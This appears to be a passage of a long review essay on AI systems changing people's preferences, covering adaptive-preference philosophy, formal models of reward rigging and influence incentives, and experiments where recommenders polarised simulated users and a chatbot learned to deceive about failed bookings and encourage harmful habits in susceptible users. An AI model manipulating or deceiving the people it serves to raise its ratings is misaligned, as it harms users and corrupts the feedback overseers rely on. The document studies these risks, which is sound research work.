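An AI can also change what people want by changing what they can get. Jon Elster's book *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are not worth having. Philosophers call a preference "adaptive" when someone forms or changes it in response to their options.

The fable of the fox and the grapes has two readings. The fox may come to believe falsely that the grapes are sour, which better information would correct. Or his tastes may change so that such grapes are now too sour for him, and then he has no false belief to correct. An AI could produce either result without persuading anyone, by withdrawing something expensive and waiting for people to lose interest in it.

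Adapting isn't always a mistake. Someone who gives up on becoming a concert pianist and comes to love teaching may have done the right thing. Defenders of adaptive preferences argue that many such preferences are fully rational, and that people's own appraisal of them distinguishes the ones worth pursuing. The teacher may endorse her change of ambition when she reflects on it, but a woman who recognises that mistreatment lowered her expectations may not endorse them.

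This defence works better for the person who adapts than for whoever limited the options. It may be sensible to stop wanting what you can't have, but that doesn't justify someone else putting it out of your reach to save money. The defence also relies on the person's judgement, which an AI may be able to change along with the preference. It is also unclear how much reflection is enough. People can endorse irrational preferences on reflection, and few could learn everything about the alternatives.

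### Asking a judge whom the intervention created

By Thaler and Sunstein's standard, a good nudge makes people better off "as judged by themselves". This standard works well when people already know what they want. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) gives the example of Luke, who has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication. His doctor sends him reminders, and he is glad to get them.

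Mary's case is harder. Her default health plan is a cheap one with limited cover, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If the default had been the expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have preferred that one. She approves whichever way the planner nudges her, so the planner can't use her approval to choose the default. Sunstein concludes that the planner has to judge her welfare directly, or look at what informed people choose for themselves. He also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where Winston Smith comes to love Big Brother.

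Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same problem with life-changing experiences, since people might be happy whichever way they choose. They think comparing welfare directly might settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

In one of Pettigrew's examples, a man prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him to adopt. He comes to love his child and is glad of the nudge, but he passes the test only because the nudge changed his values. Pettigrew compares this with reasoning that you should do something because you'll be glad you did. In another of his examples, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she doesn't wait, she will probably love her child too much to exchange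 it for any other, but that is a bad reason not to wait.

Requiring approval both before and after the change would block the nudge to adopt and stop an AI from converting unwilling people. Pettigrew doesn't think this is enough. A man might rate parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120, then adopt and find that he rates them at 12 and 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but he now has a life he rates at 12, when without adopting he would have had one he rated at 120.

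### Giving weight to past, present and future selves

Pettigrew proposes that people choose on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future. Each self rates a whole possible life by its own values, and the person deciding takes a weighted average of these ratings. In the example of the man who prefers to stay childless, Pettigrew gives three-quarters of the weight to the present self and one-quarter to the future self.

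| Choice | Present self's rating | Future self's rating | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remain childless | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Adopt | 8 | 128 | 38 |

Adoption now scores higher, and Pettigrew accepts that the government may nudge the man towards it, provided it also scores higher on his weighted ratings afterwards. For the man who would be an unhappy parent, the same weights give a score of 120 for remaining childless and 99 for adopting.

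This may be a sensible way for people to make their own decisions, but it gives an AI a reason to shape the future self. With these weights, adoption wins if the future self rates it above 24. If the future self's weight falls to a tenth, the AI has to push that rating above 48. If ratings have no upper limit, then for any weight above zero, some rating is high enough for adoption to win.

Capping ratings at 100 would help. With that cap, a future self weighted below about 4 per cent could never outvote the present one in this example, but such a low weight would give future selves almost no say. Shaping the man's values can also raise the weighted average without changing the decision. If he remains childless and the AI raises his future self's rating of that life from 12 to 40, the average rises by 7 points, though nothing else in his life has improved.

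Pettigrew thinks we should give some weight to each of our selves, except those whose values we find morally abhorrent, and that we may give more to selves who resemble us. Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, explains that this extra weight helps stop people from abandoning their values whenever they could better satisfy another set. A self that an AI has converted to easily satisfied values might therefore get very little weight.

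But favouring the future self who resembles the present one protects bad values as well as good ones. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would now commit a tenth of her retirement savings to quirky portraits but will later prefer to give the money to charity. Favouring resemblance would mean choosing the portraits, even though her later values seem morally better.

One could amend the proposal to give no weight to any self that an AI has shaped to be easy to satisfy. That would remove the incentive, but somebody would have to work out which of a person's values the AI had shaped. It would also mean ignoring the wishes of converted people, who may have no other values left.

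### People who had no earlier values

People not yet born have no earlier values to override. If an AI raised a generation to want only what is plentiful, those people would, like Mary, approve of the result no matter how the AI had steered them.

Pettigrew's discussion of people who haven't settled what they want suggests an objection that doesn't depend on their earlier values. He accepts nudges towards the ends people would have chosen if they had thought about it. He rejects letting a government choose people's ends without that constraint, and compares it to party propaganda in schools. Nobody forms their values entirely alone, but he thinks it matters when someone who helps shape them has great power over the person's life. Some liberals would forbid governments from choosing people's ends on principle, while others would argue that it is likely to turn out badly by the standards citizens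 already have.

This also answers the point that all values have outside causes. Parents, friends and books usually influence a child in different ways, whereas a single AI could push a whole generation toward the same values. On this view, whether values are legitimate depends partly on how they were formed, and the objection would stand even if everyone in that generation were happy.

The AI may also affect who is born. If Deborah waits to have a child, she will have a different child, so a child she has now can't complain that waiting would have given it a healthier life. Similarly, people who exist only because of an AI's population policy can't say that another policy would have been better for them. Anyone who objects to the policy on grounds of welfare has to compare the lives of different people, and that requires a view about what makes a life good.

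### Which theories of welfare condemn the outcome

Parfit divides theories of welfare into those based on pleasure, those based on desire, and those that list things as good or bad for people whether or not they want them. He also suggests a hybrid.

| Theory | What makes a life go well | Grounds for condemning a satisfied convert's life |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | Pleasant experience | None, unless another life would have been more pleasant |
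| Desire-based, summed | Fulfilled desires, counted by strength | None, if the new desires are strong and fulfilled |
| Desire-based, whole-life | The life the person prefers as a whole | A preference for the old life that survives the change |
| Objective list | Goods such as knowledge, achievement and love | Manipulation, and the loss of these goods |
| Hybrid | Having such goods and strongly wanting them | The loss of these goods, however content the person is |

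Hedonists would at least reject Parfit's drug as he describes it, because it produces no pleasure. But they disagree about what pleasure is. Parfit mentions that Freud, near the end of his life, refused painkillers because he preferred thinking clearly in torment to being confused and euphoric. If the better experience is the one a person prefers, Freud was right to refuse, but an AI could make the drugged state better for him by changing his preference.

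On desire theories, deception can be bad for someone who never finds out about it. Parfit describes a version that counts every desire about one's own life, including a desire not to be deceived. If the theory also counts past desires, a similar desire not to be manipulated could count against secretly changing a person's values, even after the person has lost that desire. But if the theory adds desires up, enough strong new ones can outweigh the lost one.

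The same version has trouble with a man imagined by the philosopher John Rawls, who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. He knows he could do important work in mathematics but still prefers counting grass. The theory implies that this could be the best life for him, and his preference is the kind that an AI looking for easily satisfied values would choose.

An objective-list theorist can say that a man who spends his life counting grass is missing out on achievement, even if he has wanted to do it since childhood and nobody manipulated him. This is the clearest ground for objecting to easily satisfied values in people who never had any others. Parfit includes being manipulated, deceived and deprived of liberty among the things that might be bad for people, so an objective-list theorist can also condemn the way an AI brought those values about. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI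 Economics*, Ruan (2026) proposes a related standard based on people's lasting capability to flourish, and warns that an AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create.

The hybrid theory would stop an AI from scoring well by making people want to count blades of grass. It would still reward the AI for making people want good things they already have. If someone has knowledge and friendship but little desire for either, making them want both would improve their life under this theory.

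An AI that served an objective list directly would have no reason to make people easier to please, unless the list included their satisfaction. But somebody would have to write the list, and the AI would keep serving it even if later generations had good reasons to think it was wrong.

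## Mathematical models of the incentive

The earlier example of converting people to easier values used one set of invented figures, but two papers analyze more generally when a machine gains by changing the standard it is judged by. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, model a machine that learns its goal by asking people. Carroll and colleagues model a machine that can change the people themselves. Both models concern only which plan scores highest, so neither requires a theory of what makes a life go well.

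### Learning a goal while pursuing it

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") tries out actions and learns to score highly on a reward function, which gives a number to each course of events. Good reward functions are hard to write, so designers often have the agent learn one from people. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that is already trying to score well while it learns the reward function. People's answers then affect its score, so it has a reason to prefer some answers to others.

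The paper defines a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each candidate reward function after any complete history of actions and observations, and it defines three properties of such processes.

- A process is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the world, outside the agent's control, fix the probability of each reward function. The agent's actions can only reveal those facts.
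- A process is **unriggable** if the agent's choice of actions makes no difference to the reward function it should expect to end up with, on average.
- A process is **riggable** if some choice of actions does change that average.

Let π be a policy, a rule for choosing actions. Let *M*(*x*) be the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history *x*. The process is unriggable if, starting from any point along the way, the sum of P(*x* | π) × *M*(*x*) over all histories is the same for every π.

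The running example is a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child can ask one parent and will adopt whichever career that parent names. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker's reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor's gives 1.

| What the child believes | Type of process | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor" | Uninfluenceable | Asking either parent reveals the same fact |
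| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | Unriggable but influenceable | Both parents offer the same odds, but if they disagree, the choice of parent settles the career |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Riggable | The child picks the career by picking the parent |

In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. The child hardly learns anything by asking, since it knew both answers beforehand.

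A target of the values people end up with is riggable whenever the AI's actions affect which values those are likely to be. Armstrong and colleagues make a similar point about a goal written on paper in an envelope. If someone wrote it an hour ago, the agent can't change it. If someone will write it in an hour's time, the agent can write it itself. (They would repair this by using the goal people would have written had nobody turned the agent on.)

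They also expect that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This is a problem for anyone who wants an AI to keep up with moral change.

### Accepting a certain loss

Now suppose that asking the mother costs the child 1 point, whichever career follows.

| | Score by the banker's reward function | Score by the doctor's reward function |
|---|---|---|
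| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both candidate reward functions. But a child scores 9 by asking the mother and becoming a banker, and only 1 by asking the father and becoming a doctor. The child therefore asks the mother, even though the loss is certain from the start.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never accepts a guaranteed loss when it follows its best policy. An agent with a riggable process may or may not, depending on the numbers. But they also prove that any riggable process can be given different reward functions, with its structure unchanged, so that the best policy does accept a guaranteed loss.

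They also trained a simple learning agent on a small grid version of the example. The agent could walk to either parent, to some money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step reduced its score by 0.1. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the agent walked to the mother and then back to the money, scoring 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9 by the banker's standard, but that standard applied only after the agent had heard the mother's answer.

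When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent asked neither. Until it asked, it was scored by the average of the two reward functions, so taking the money earned it 4.9. Under the "doctor" reward function, which either parent would have confirmed, the same choice earned −0.1. An AI that served people's later values might similarly avoid starting a conversation that would make them harder to please.

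### Exploiting a process with no expected direction

Even when a process is unriggable, an agent may still gain by changing its reward. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss to decide its side. It normally gets 1 point if its side wins, but before the toss it can reverse the reward, so that it gets the point if the other side wins. Either way, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the reward, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

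The condition restricts how likely each reward function is, but not when each one applies. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible worlds is large enough, an unriggable process always leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable process. But the equivalent process can be strange. For the child whose parents answer by separate coin tosses, it can involve a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker reward function minus half the doctor reward function.

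Russell's test of preference-neutrality, from *Human Compatible*, has the same gap. Unriggability is stricter about forecasts because it uses the agent's own probabilities rather than the person's expectations. But both tests concern the expected direction of change, and an AI can exploit a process whose changes have no expected direction.

Suppose a lottery will give Harriet a home in the city or in the country, with equal probability. Before the draw, the robot Robbie chooses between two ways of arranging a year away for her:

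- Random hosts would leave her with an even chance of preferring either kind of life, whatever the draw.
- Matched hosts would love cities if she wins a city home and the countryside if she wins a country one, and she would pick up their tastes.

When Harriet signs up, both arrangements give her an even chance of each preference, so both are preference-neutral. She gets the home she wants half the time with random hosts and every time with matched hosts. A machine rewarded for satisfying her would choose the matched hosts, whether or not she would approve. The matched hosts would fail Russell's test if it were repeated after the draw, so the test has to apply at every stage to be useful. Even then, it wouldn't help in the chess game, where the toss settles the reward at once and leaves no later stage to test.

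### A model in which people change

The parents in the career example never change their minds. Carroll and colleagues let the AI change the person it serves. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, which has a single fixed reward function. Their Dynamic Reward MDP has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, each written θ;
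- *A*, the actions open to the AI;
- *T*, a transition rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the AI's action;
- *R*θ, a reward function for each cognitive state.

A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each reward function can score every action, including actions the AI takes while the person is in some other cognitive state. This lets the model represent someone who objects today to being manipulated next year, even though they would be happy with it then.

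A model of this kind is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. Designers then have to choose which of those functions to judge by. Carroll and colleagues argue that designers still face this choice if they treat the person's mind as part of the world and use a single reward function that depends on it. In their view, the most natural way of doing this scores each moment by the mind the person has at that moment, so the standard changes as the person's mind does.

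The definition of influence compares the AI's policy with π₀, the policy of always doing nothing. Let ξθ be a path of cognitive states. An objective has an influence incentive if P(ξθ | π\*) ≠ P(ξθ | π₀) for every policy π\* that is optimal under that objective, meaning that every optimal policy makes some paths more or less likely than they would be if the AI did nothing.

This definition also covers side effects. For example, if an objective rewarded an AI for acting at random, and random actions happened to change people, the objective would have an influence incentive even though the AI gained nothing from the change. Everitt and colleagues' definition of an instrumental goal is narrower, because it requires the change to raise the agent's observed reward.

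### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can turn a man named Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy content. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Each version of Bob scores every action.

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

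Natural Bob wants the AI never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Let *H* be the number of steps the AI plans for. Under a rolling target, Bob's values at each step determine that step's score. If the AI shows the content every time, natural Bob judges the first step and the conspiracy theorist judges the rest, so the total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1). If the target is Bob's end values, the final Bob judges every step, so the total is 100*H*. Doing nothing gives 10*H* under either target.

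| Steps planned | Do nothing, either target | Influence Bob, rolling target | Influence Bob, target of end values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |

Under a rolling target, influence is the best plan for three or more steps. Under a target of end values, it is best even for a single step, because that target doesn't count the ratings of the Bob who objected. Natural Bob would rate ten steps of influence at −1,000.

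Carroll and colleagues argue that both targets resemble real training methods. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning typically count each click as it happens, much like a rolling target. Chatbot developers often train the model on people's comparisons of finished answers. This is closer to a target of end values, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

A defender of the rolling target could object that −100 is too small a penalty if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad for natural Bob. His penalty for the first step would have to exceed 800 to stop an AI that plans ten steps ahead. But Carroll and colleagues point out that if natural Bob may raise his penalty to get his way, the conspiracy theorist may raise his reward in response, and the two could continue indefinitely.

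The same numbers also fit a case that many people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once the nudges get her moving, she is glad of them. If her two reward functions match Bob's, no objective that depends only on the mathematics can favor nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone. A richer model could distinguish the two cases, but someone would have to decide which further facts matter.

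A rolling target can even favour a change that the person rejects both before and after it. In another example from the same paper, a person starts in a state where being left alone scores 5 and being influenced scores 0. Influence moves them to a state where being left alone scores 25 and being influenced scores 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states, but the rolling target favours influence because the person stays in the high-scoring state only while the influence continues.

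| Plan for ten steps | Rolling target | Original self's rating | Changed self's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 50 | 50 | 250 |
| Influence for nine steps, then stop | 185 | 5 | 205 |

Like the child who asked the mother, the agent picks a plan that is worse by every available standard, because the plan changes which standard applies. The case also shows how much a rolling target relies on comparing scores between selves. If the changed self merely uses bigger numbers, the extra 135 points benefit no one.

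### When influence pays in the long run

Bob's case depends on particular numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result, their Theorem 1. It concerns finite models with two cognitive states, θ₀ (the original) and θ₁ (the changed one). Nothing in these models happens by chance, the AI is able to turn θ₀ into θ₁, and the change is permanent. Let r̄ be the average rolling reward per step over an endless future. A rolling target has an influence incentive for any long enough horizon if some policy π satisfies

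r̄(π, *s*′, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

for a positive number ε. Here *s*₀ is the starting state of the world, *s*′ is its state just after the change, and the maximum covers every policy π′ that never makes the change. In words, if the AI can eventually earn more per step from the changed person than it could ever earn from the original one, then a sufficiently far-sighted AI changes the person.

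The condition doesn't depend on how badly the AI scores while bringing about the change. Reaching the point of change takes a fixed number of steps, so their effect on the average score shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows. The theorem therefore doesn't show how long the horizon must be before influence raises that average.

The break-even condition from the earlier illustration, *k* < (*h* − *e*)*T*, supplies that number. The yearly saving *h* − *e* plays the part of the gap between the averages, and *k* is the one-off cost. For Bob, the gap is 100 − 10 = 90 points a step. The one-off loss is 200, because the first step scores −100 instead of +100. Influence pays once *H* is more than 200/90, or about 2.2, which is why it wins from the third step. (The theorem doesn't strictly cover Bob, since doing nothing restores him, but an AI that keeps influencing him faces the same sum.)

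The theorem also relies on adding up rewards without discounting the future. If each step's reward counted for a fixed fraction less than the one before, even endless gains would add up to a finite total, and a large enough one-time loss could outweigh it.

The condition often fails. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would dislike the life if he led it. An AI could push him to become one, but under a rolling target it has no reason to, because Derek the poet would give it low scores. The condition can also hold for harmless changes. A pupil who comes to love mathematics may be easier to satisfy for years afterwards, and the theorem applies to the teaching that caused this just as it does to Bob's conversion.

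### Shorter and longer planning

If planning far ahead rewards an AI for influencing people, having it plan over shorter periods removes some of the incentives to do so. A system that trains over three steps can't learn a form of influence that takes ten, and it won't use a quicker form if it can't make up the lost reward within three. But a short horizon can also keep the system from accounting for the drawbacks of influence.

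Carroll and colleagues use clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned and less interested in later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead serves clickbait, but it would serve news if it planned further ahead.

Lengthening the horizon can then create a different problem. Suppose, with invented figures, that a recommender must pick one approach and keep to it. News earns 5 points a day. Clickbait earns 8 points on the first day and 1 a day after that. Getting users addicted takes ten days, earning 4 points a day during that time and 9 a day afterwards.

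| Days planned ahead | News | Clickbait | Addiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 12 | 60 | 19 | 58 |
| 13 | 65 | 20 | 67 |

The recommender serves clickbait if it plans for one day, serves news if it plans for two to twelve days, and makes people addicted if it plans for thirteen or more. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They raise the risk of addiction only as a hypothetical, and say it was still unclear whether recommenders in use had discovered harmful long-term strategies.

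There may also be no single safe cut-off for how far ahead the AI plans. In one of their worked cases, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, down past zero. Influence beats doing nothing only if the AI plans 6 to 15 steps ahead. In a more contrived case, influence is best when the AI plans an odd number of steps ahead and never when the number is even.

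A system's behavior depends on more than the length of its planning horizon. If a recommender's service ends after ten days and it plans for all ten, it serves clickbait on the last day because it has no future trust to lose. If it instead plans ten days ahead every morning, it never reaches the last day of its plan and keeps serving news. A system can also be less short-sighted than it looks. Carroll and colleagues mention that in 2016 YouTube's recommender aimed for watch time over a whole session, so a system that chose only one video at a time could still learn which sequences kept people watching.

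### What the models assume

Carroll and colleagues assume complete knowledge of everyone's possible reward functions and of how the AI's actions move people between them. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since even complete knowledge doesn't settle which reward function should count. That seems right as a point about ethics, but the assumption is more questionable if the model is used to predict what an AI will do. An AI that can't foresee how someone will change can't plan to change them, though it might still learn to do so by trial and error.

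Both papers also describe what the best policies do. Armstrong and colleagues' learning program found such policies in a world with only 36 states, twelve squares combined with three possible beliefs. The proofs don't show which second-best policies a system would settle on in a larger world.

The definition of influence depends on the AI having a meaningful way to do nothing, but a recommender always has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count serving news as doing nothing and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. If they had counted serving clickbait as doing nothing, serving news would have been classed as influence.

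Cognitive states are also much broader than values. They can include hunger, a bad mood or a false belief, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate these from preferences. Carroll and colleagues agree that it would be odd to call a change of belief a change in someone's reward function. So a proof that an AI gains by changing θ doesn't prove that it gains by changing anyone's values, since the change could be as simple as cheering people up before asking for a rating.

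### From one person to a population

Carroll and colleagues suggest that θ could represent the combined preferences of a whole society, but they don't develop the idea. Their definition of influence would then also cover an AI that changes who makes up the population. However, a single θ would hide how people influence one another and which of them lose out.

Two papers from 2026 come close to the missing model. *Constructive Alignment* describes how an AI shifts one person's preferences over time. Tomašev and colleagues build on that work to model whole populations, but their assistants don't choose where to lead people. For a single person, leaving out random changes and the influence of neighbours, the rates of change are

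d*V*/d*t* = α(*M* − *V*) + *w*(*E* − *V*) and d*M*/d*t* = λ(*V* − *M*).

*V* stands for the person's values, *M* for the assistant's record of them, and *E* for the values that would best suit current circumstances. The number α sets how strongly the assistant influences the person, *w* sets how quickly the person adapts to circumstances, and λ sets how quickly the assistant updates its record.

If circumstances change at a steady speed, the person's values lag behind by that speed multiplied by (α + λ)/(λ*w*). With the paper's default settings (α = λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the multiplier is 40. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20, so the pull doubles the lag. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, in this one-person case, a stronger pull always increases the combined error of person and assistant.

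These equations would become a model of the influence incentive if the AI could choose *M*. Suppose every assistant pulled people towards the same easily satisfied values, *M*\*, while circumstances stayed the same for everyone. People's values would settle where the pull of the AI balances the pull of their circumstances, at *V* = (α*M*\* + *wE*)/(α + *w*). With the default settings, that is two-thirds of the way from the values that suit their circumstances to the values the AI chose. Their neighbours' influence would not reduce this shift, because the neighbours would have moved just as far.

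But people would drift back toward their old values if the assistants stopped influencing them, so the influence would take resources every year as well as at the start. If maintaining the change takes *m* a year, the break-even condition becomes *k* < (*h* − *e* − *m*)*T*. When *m* is larger than the yearly saving, *h* − *e*, changing people's values is never worthwhile, however far ahead the AI plans.

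## Simulations and training experiments

Experiments can test whether a system in training finds the plans that the proofs show are best, but some support stronger claims than others. In some, the researchers write the AI's influence on people into the simulation, and the AI only has to exploit it. In others, the AI discovers a way to influence people that nobody described to it. None of these experiments has shown an AI going further and changing real people's lasting values, not just their approval in the moment.

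### Recommenders with simulated users

The early experiments used recommender systems. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive to change users "present" if changing them would improve the system's score, and "revealed" if the training method would lead a capable enough learner to act on it. Designers can try to hide such an incentive by training the system only on its immediate reward.

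Krueger and colleagues tested the safeguard of training an agent only on immediate reward. In their game, an agent plays repeated rounds against its own previous move. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains a full point in the next round. An agent that learns only from immediate reward should therefore not learn to cooperate, and under a standard learning method it didn't. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations the agents often cooperated, even though each one still learned only from immediate reward.

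Q-learning, another common method, sometimes failed the test even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It rarely changed its move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too. The reward for that earlier move made the current one look profitable. Setting a system's planning horizon to a single step therefore doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

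The same paper describes a simulated news service in which a recommender has to predict clicks. Showing users a type of article raises their interest in it, and users who like what they see come back more often. Over 20 paired runs, population-based training made the predictions more accurate but also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which fits the earlier point that better planners are more likely to find the influential plan. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user.

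Krueger and colleagues built both effects into the simulation, so their recommender exploited an influence they had given it. Surprisingly, changing the training method was enough to make it do this, without changing the objective. They also tried a remedy that moves each learner between separate copies of the simulation, so that a different learner benefits from any change it makes. This mostly worked in the game but not in the news service.

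Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) came closer to the case of manufactured values in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They represented each simulated user's preferences as a direction on a circle, initially near 130 degrees. In two regions of the circle, users choose less randomly, which makes them easier to engage. Users also drift towards preferences that they expect the available content to satisfy. One recommender maximised engagement over the long term, the other one step at a time. The researchers then used three sets of preferences to evaluate the users' choices.

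| Recommender | Score by preferences held at the time | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences users would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Far-sighted, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The three scores correspond to a rolling target, a snapshot target and a rough version of the no-AI baseline. On the rolling score, the far-sighted recommender did 31 per cent better than the short-sighted one by steering users into one region of the circle, where they chose things that were worth nothing by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender steered users the same way, but less strongly.

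The penalty adds the other two scores to the training objective with equal weight. It kept users much closer to where they began, but it reduced the far-sighted recommender's engagement by about 30 per cent, which is more than the "slight" reduction the paper describes. A company would have got more engagement from the short-sighted recommender with no penalty. The penalised far-sighted recommender had the highest total across the three scores, but this is weak evidence that users were better off, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total.

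Nobody can observe real users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices. When they used this network to train and judge recommenders, the penalised far-sighted recommender still scored higher than the unpenalised one. The network estimated a total of 15.15 for the penalised recommender, close to the true total of 15.52. It was least accurate about the unpenalised recommender, which did the most harm, estimating 7.17 when the true total was 3.36.

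Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which the far-sighted recommender would act on its incentive. They also use "preferences" to mean whatever explains a user's choices at the moment, which they accept fits long-term preferences poorly.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a third simulation, in which a recommender shows a user 30 political articles one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, an effect the researchers based on studies of social media.

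The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it inferred the user's politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it did not try to shift centrists because it could not polarise them. The strategy also generalised to four kinds of user that were not included in training.

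The calculation is the same as in the earlier illustration of converting people. Replacing a left-wing article with a right-wing one reduces expected clicks by 0.3. With 20 articles still to come, the swap increases total expected clicks if it raises the chance of a click on each later article by more than 1.5 percentage points.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this recommender with a cruder one that picks articles at random for the first third of the session and then sticks with the most successful source. The crude recommender earned similar rewards, though its method was not designed to polarise users. This suggests that the influence brought little extra reward, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising strategy. A system might therefore learn to influence people even where its owner would lose almost nothing by forbidding it. It is hard to say how far this applies outside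 the simulation, because the recommender had only three possible actions and the researchers had built a strong effect into one of them.

Researchers have since begun to replace these hand-written users with learned ones. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains recommenders against a language model that uses a person's history to predict how they will react to the next item. A recommender trained this way could learn to change users only if the predictor had learned how earlier items affect later reactions. The influence would then come from records of real behaviour rather than from an equation chosen to produce it.

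### Language models trained on user feedback

Because a chatbot can write anything, researchers don't have to specify in advance how it might influence people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, examined what behaviour a model would develop in this setting. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all of their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers trained the model using the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the bottom-rated sixteenth as bad ones. Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme.

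| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chats | Support for a harmful habit | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip or a table | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky activity | The user going ahead, then enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree strongly with any view, however extreme |

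Not everyone in therapy would reward bad advice, so the researchers made only some of the users susceptible to it. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The descriptions portrayed susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the model still learned to target them when the researchers removed these hints. Because so few users were affected, the harm would hardly show in an average over all users.

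The researchers decided in advance what simulated users would reward. In the advice setting, they also arranged for the risky activity to go well, which they admit is unrealistic. But they didn't write the model's tactics, so their results are better evidence of an AI discovering a means of influence than any of the recommender studies.

The booking setting comes closest to manufactured values. The booking tool always failed, so the model could not give users the ticket they wanted. One of its solutions was to make them doubt that they wanted it, for instance by asking whether they were sure about New York in such weather. A user who no longer wants a ticket is easier to satisfy. But the conversations lasted only two turns, and the users were simulated, so they could not later regret staying home. Williams and colleagues classify their findings as feedback gaming, not a lasting change of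 values.

They tried two kinds of safeguard. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training. Even when these made up three-quarters of the data, the model in the therapy setting remained about as harmful. It did do better on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking.

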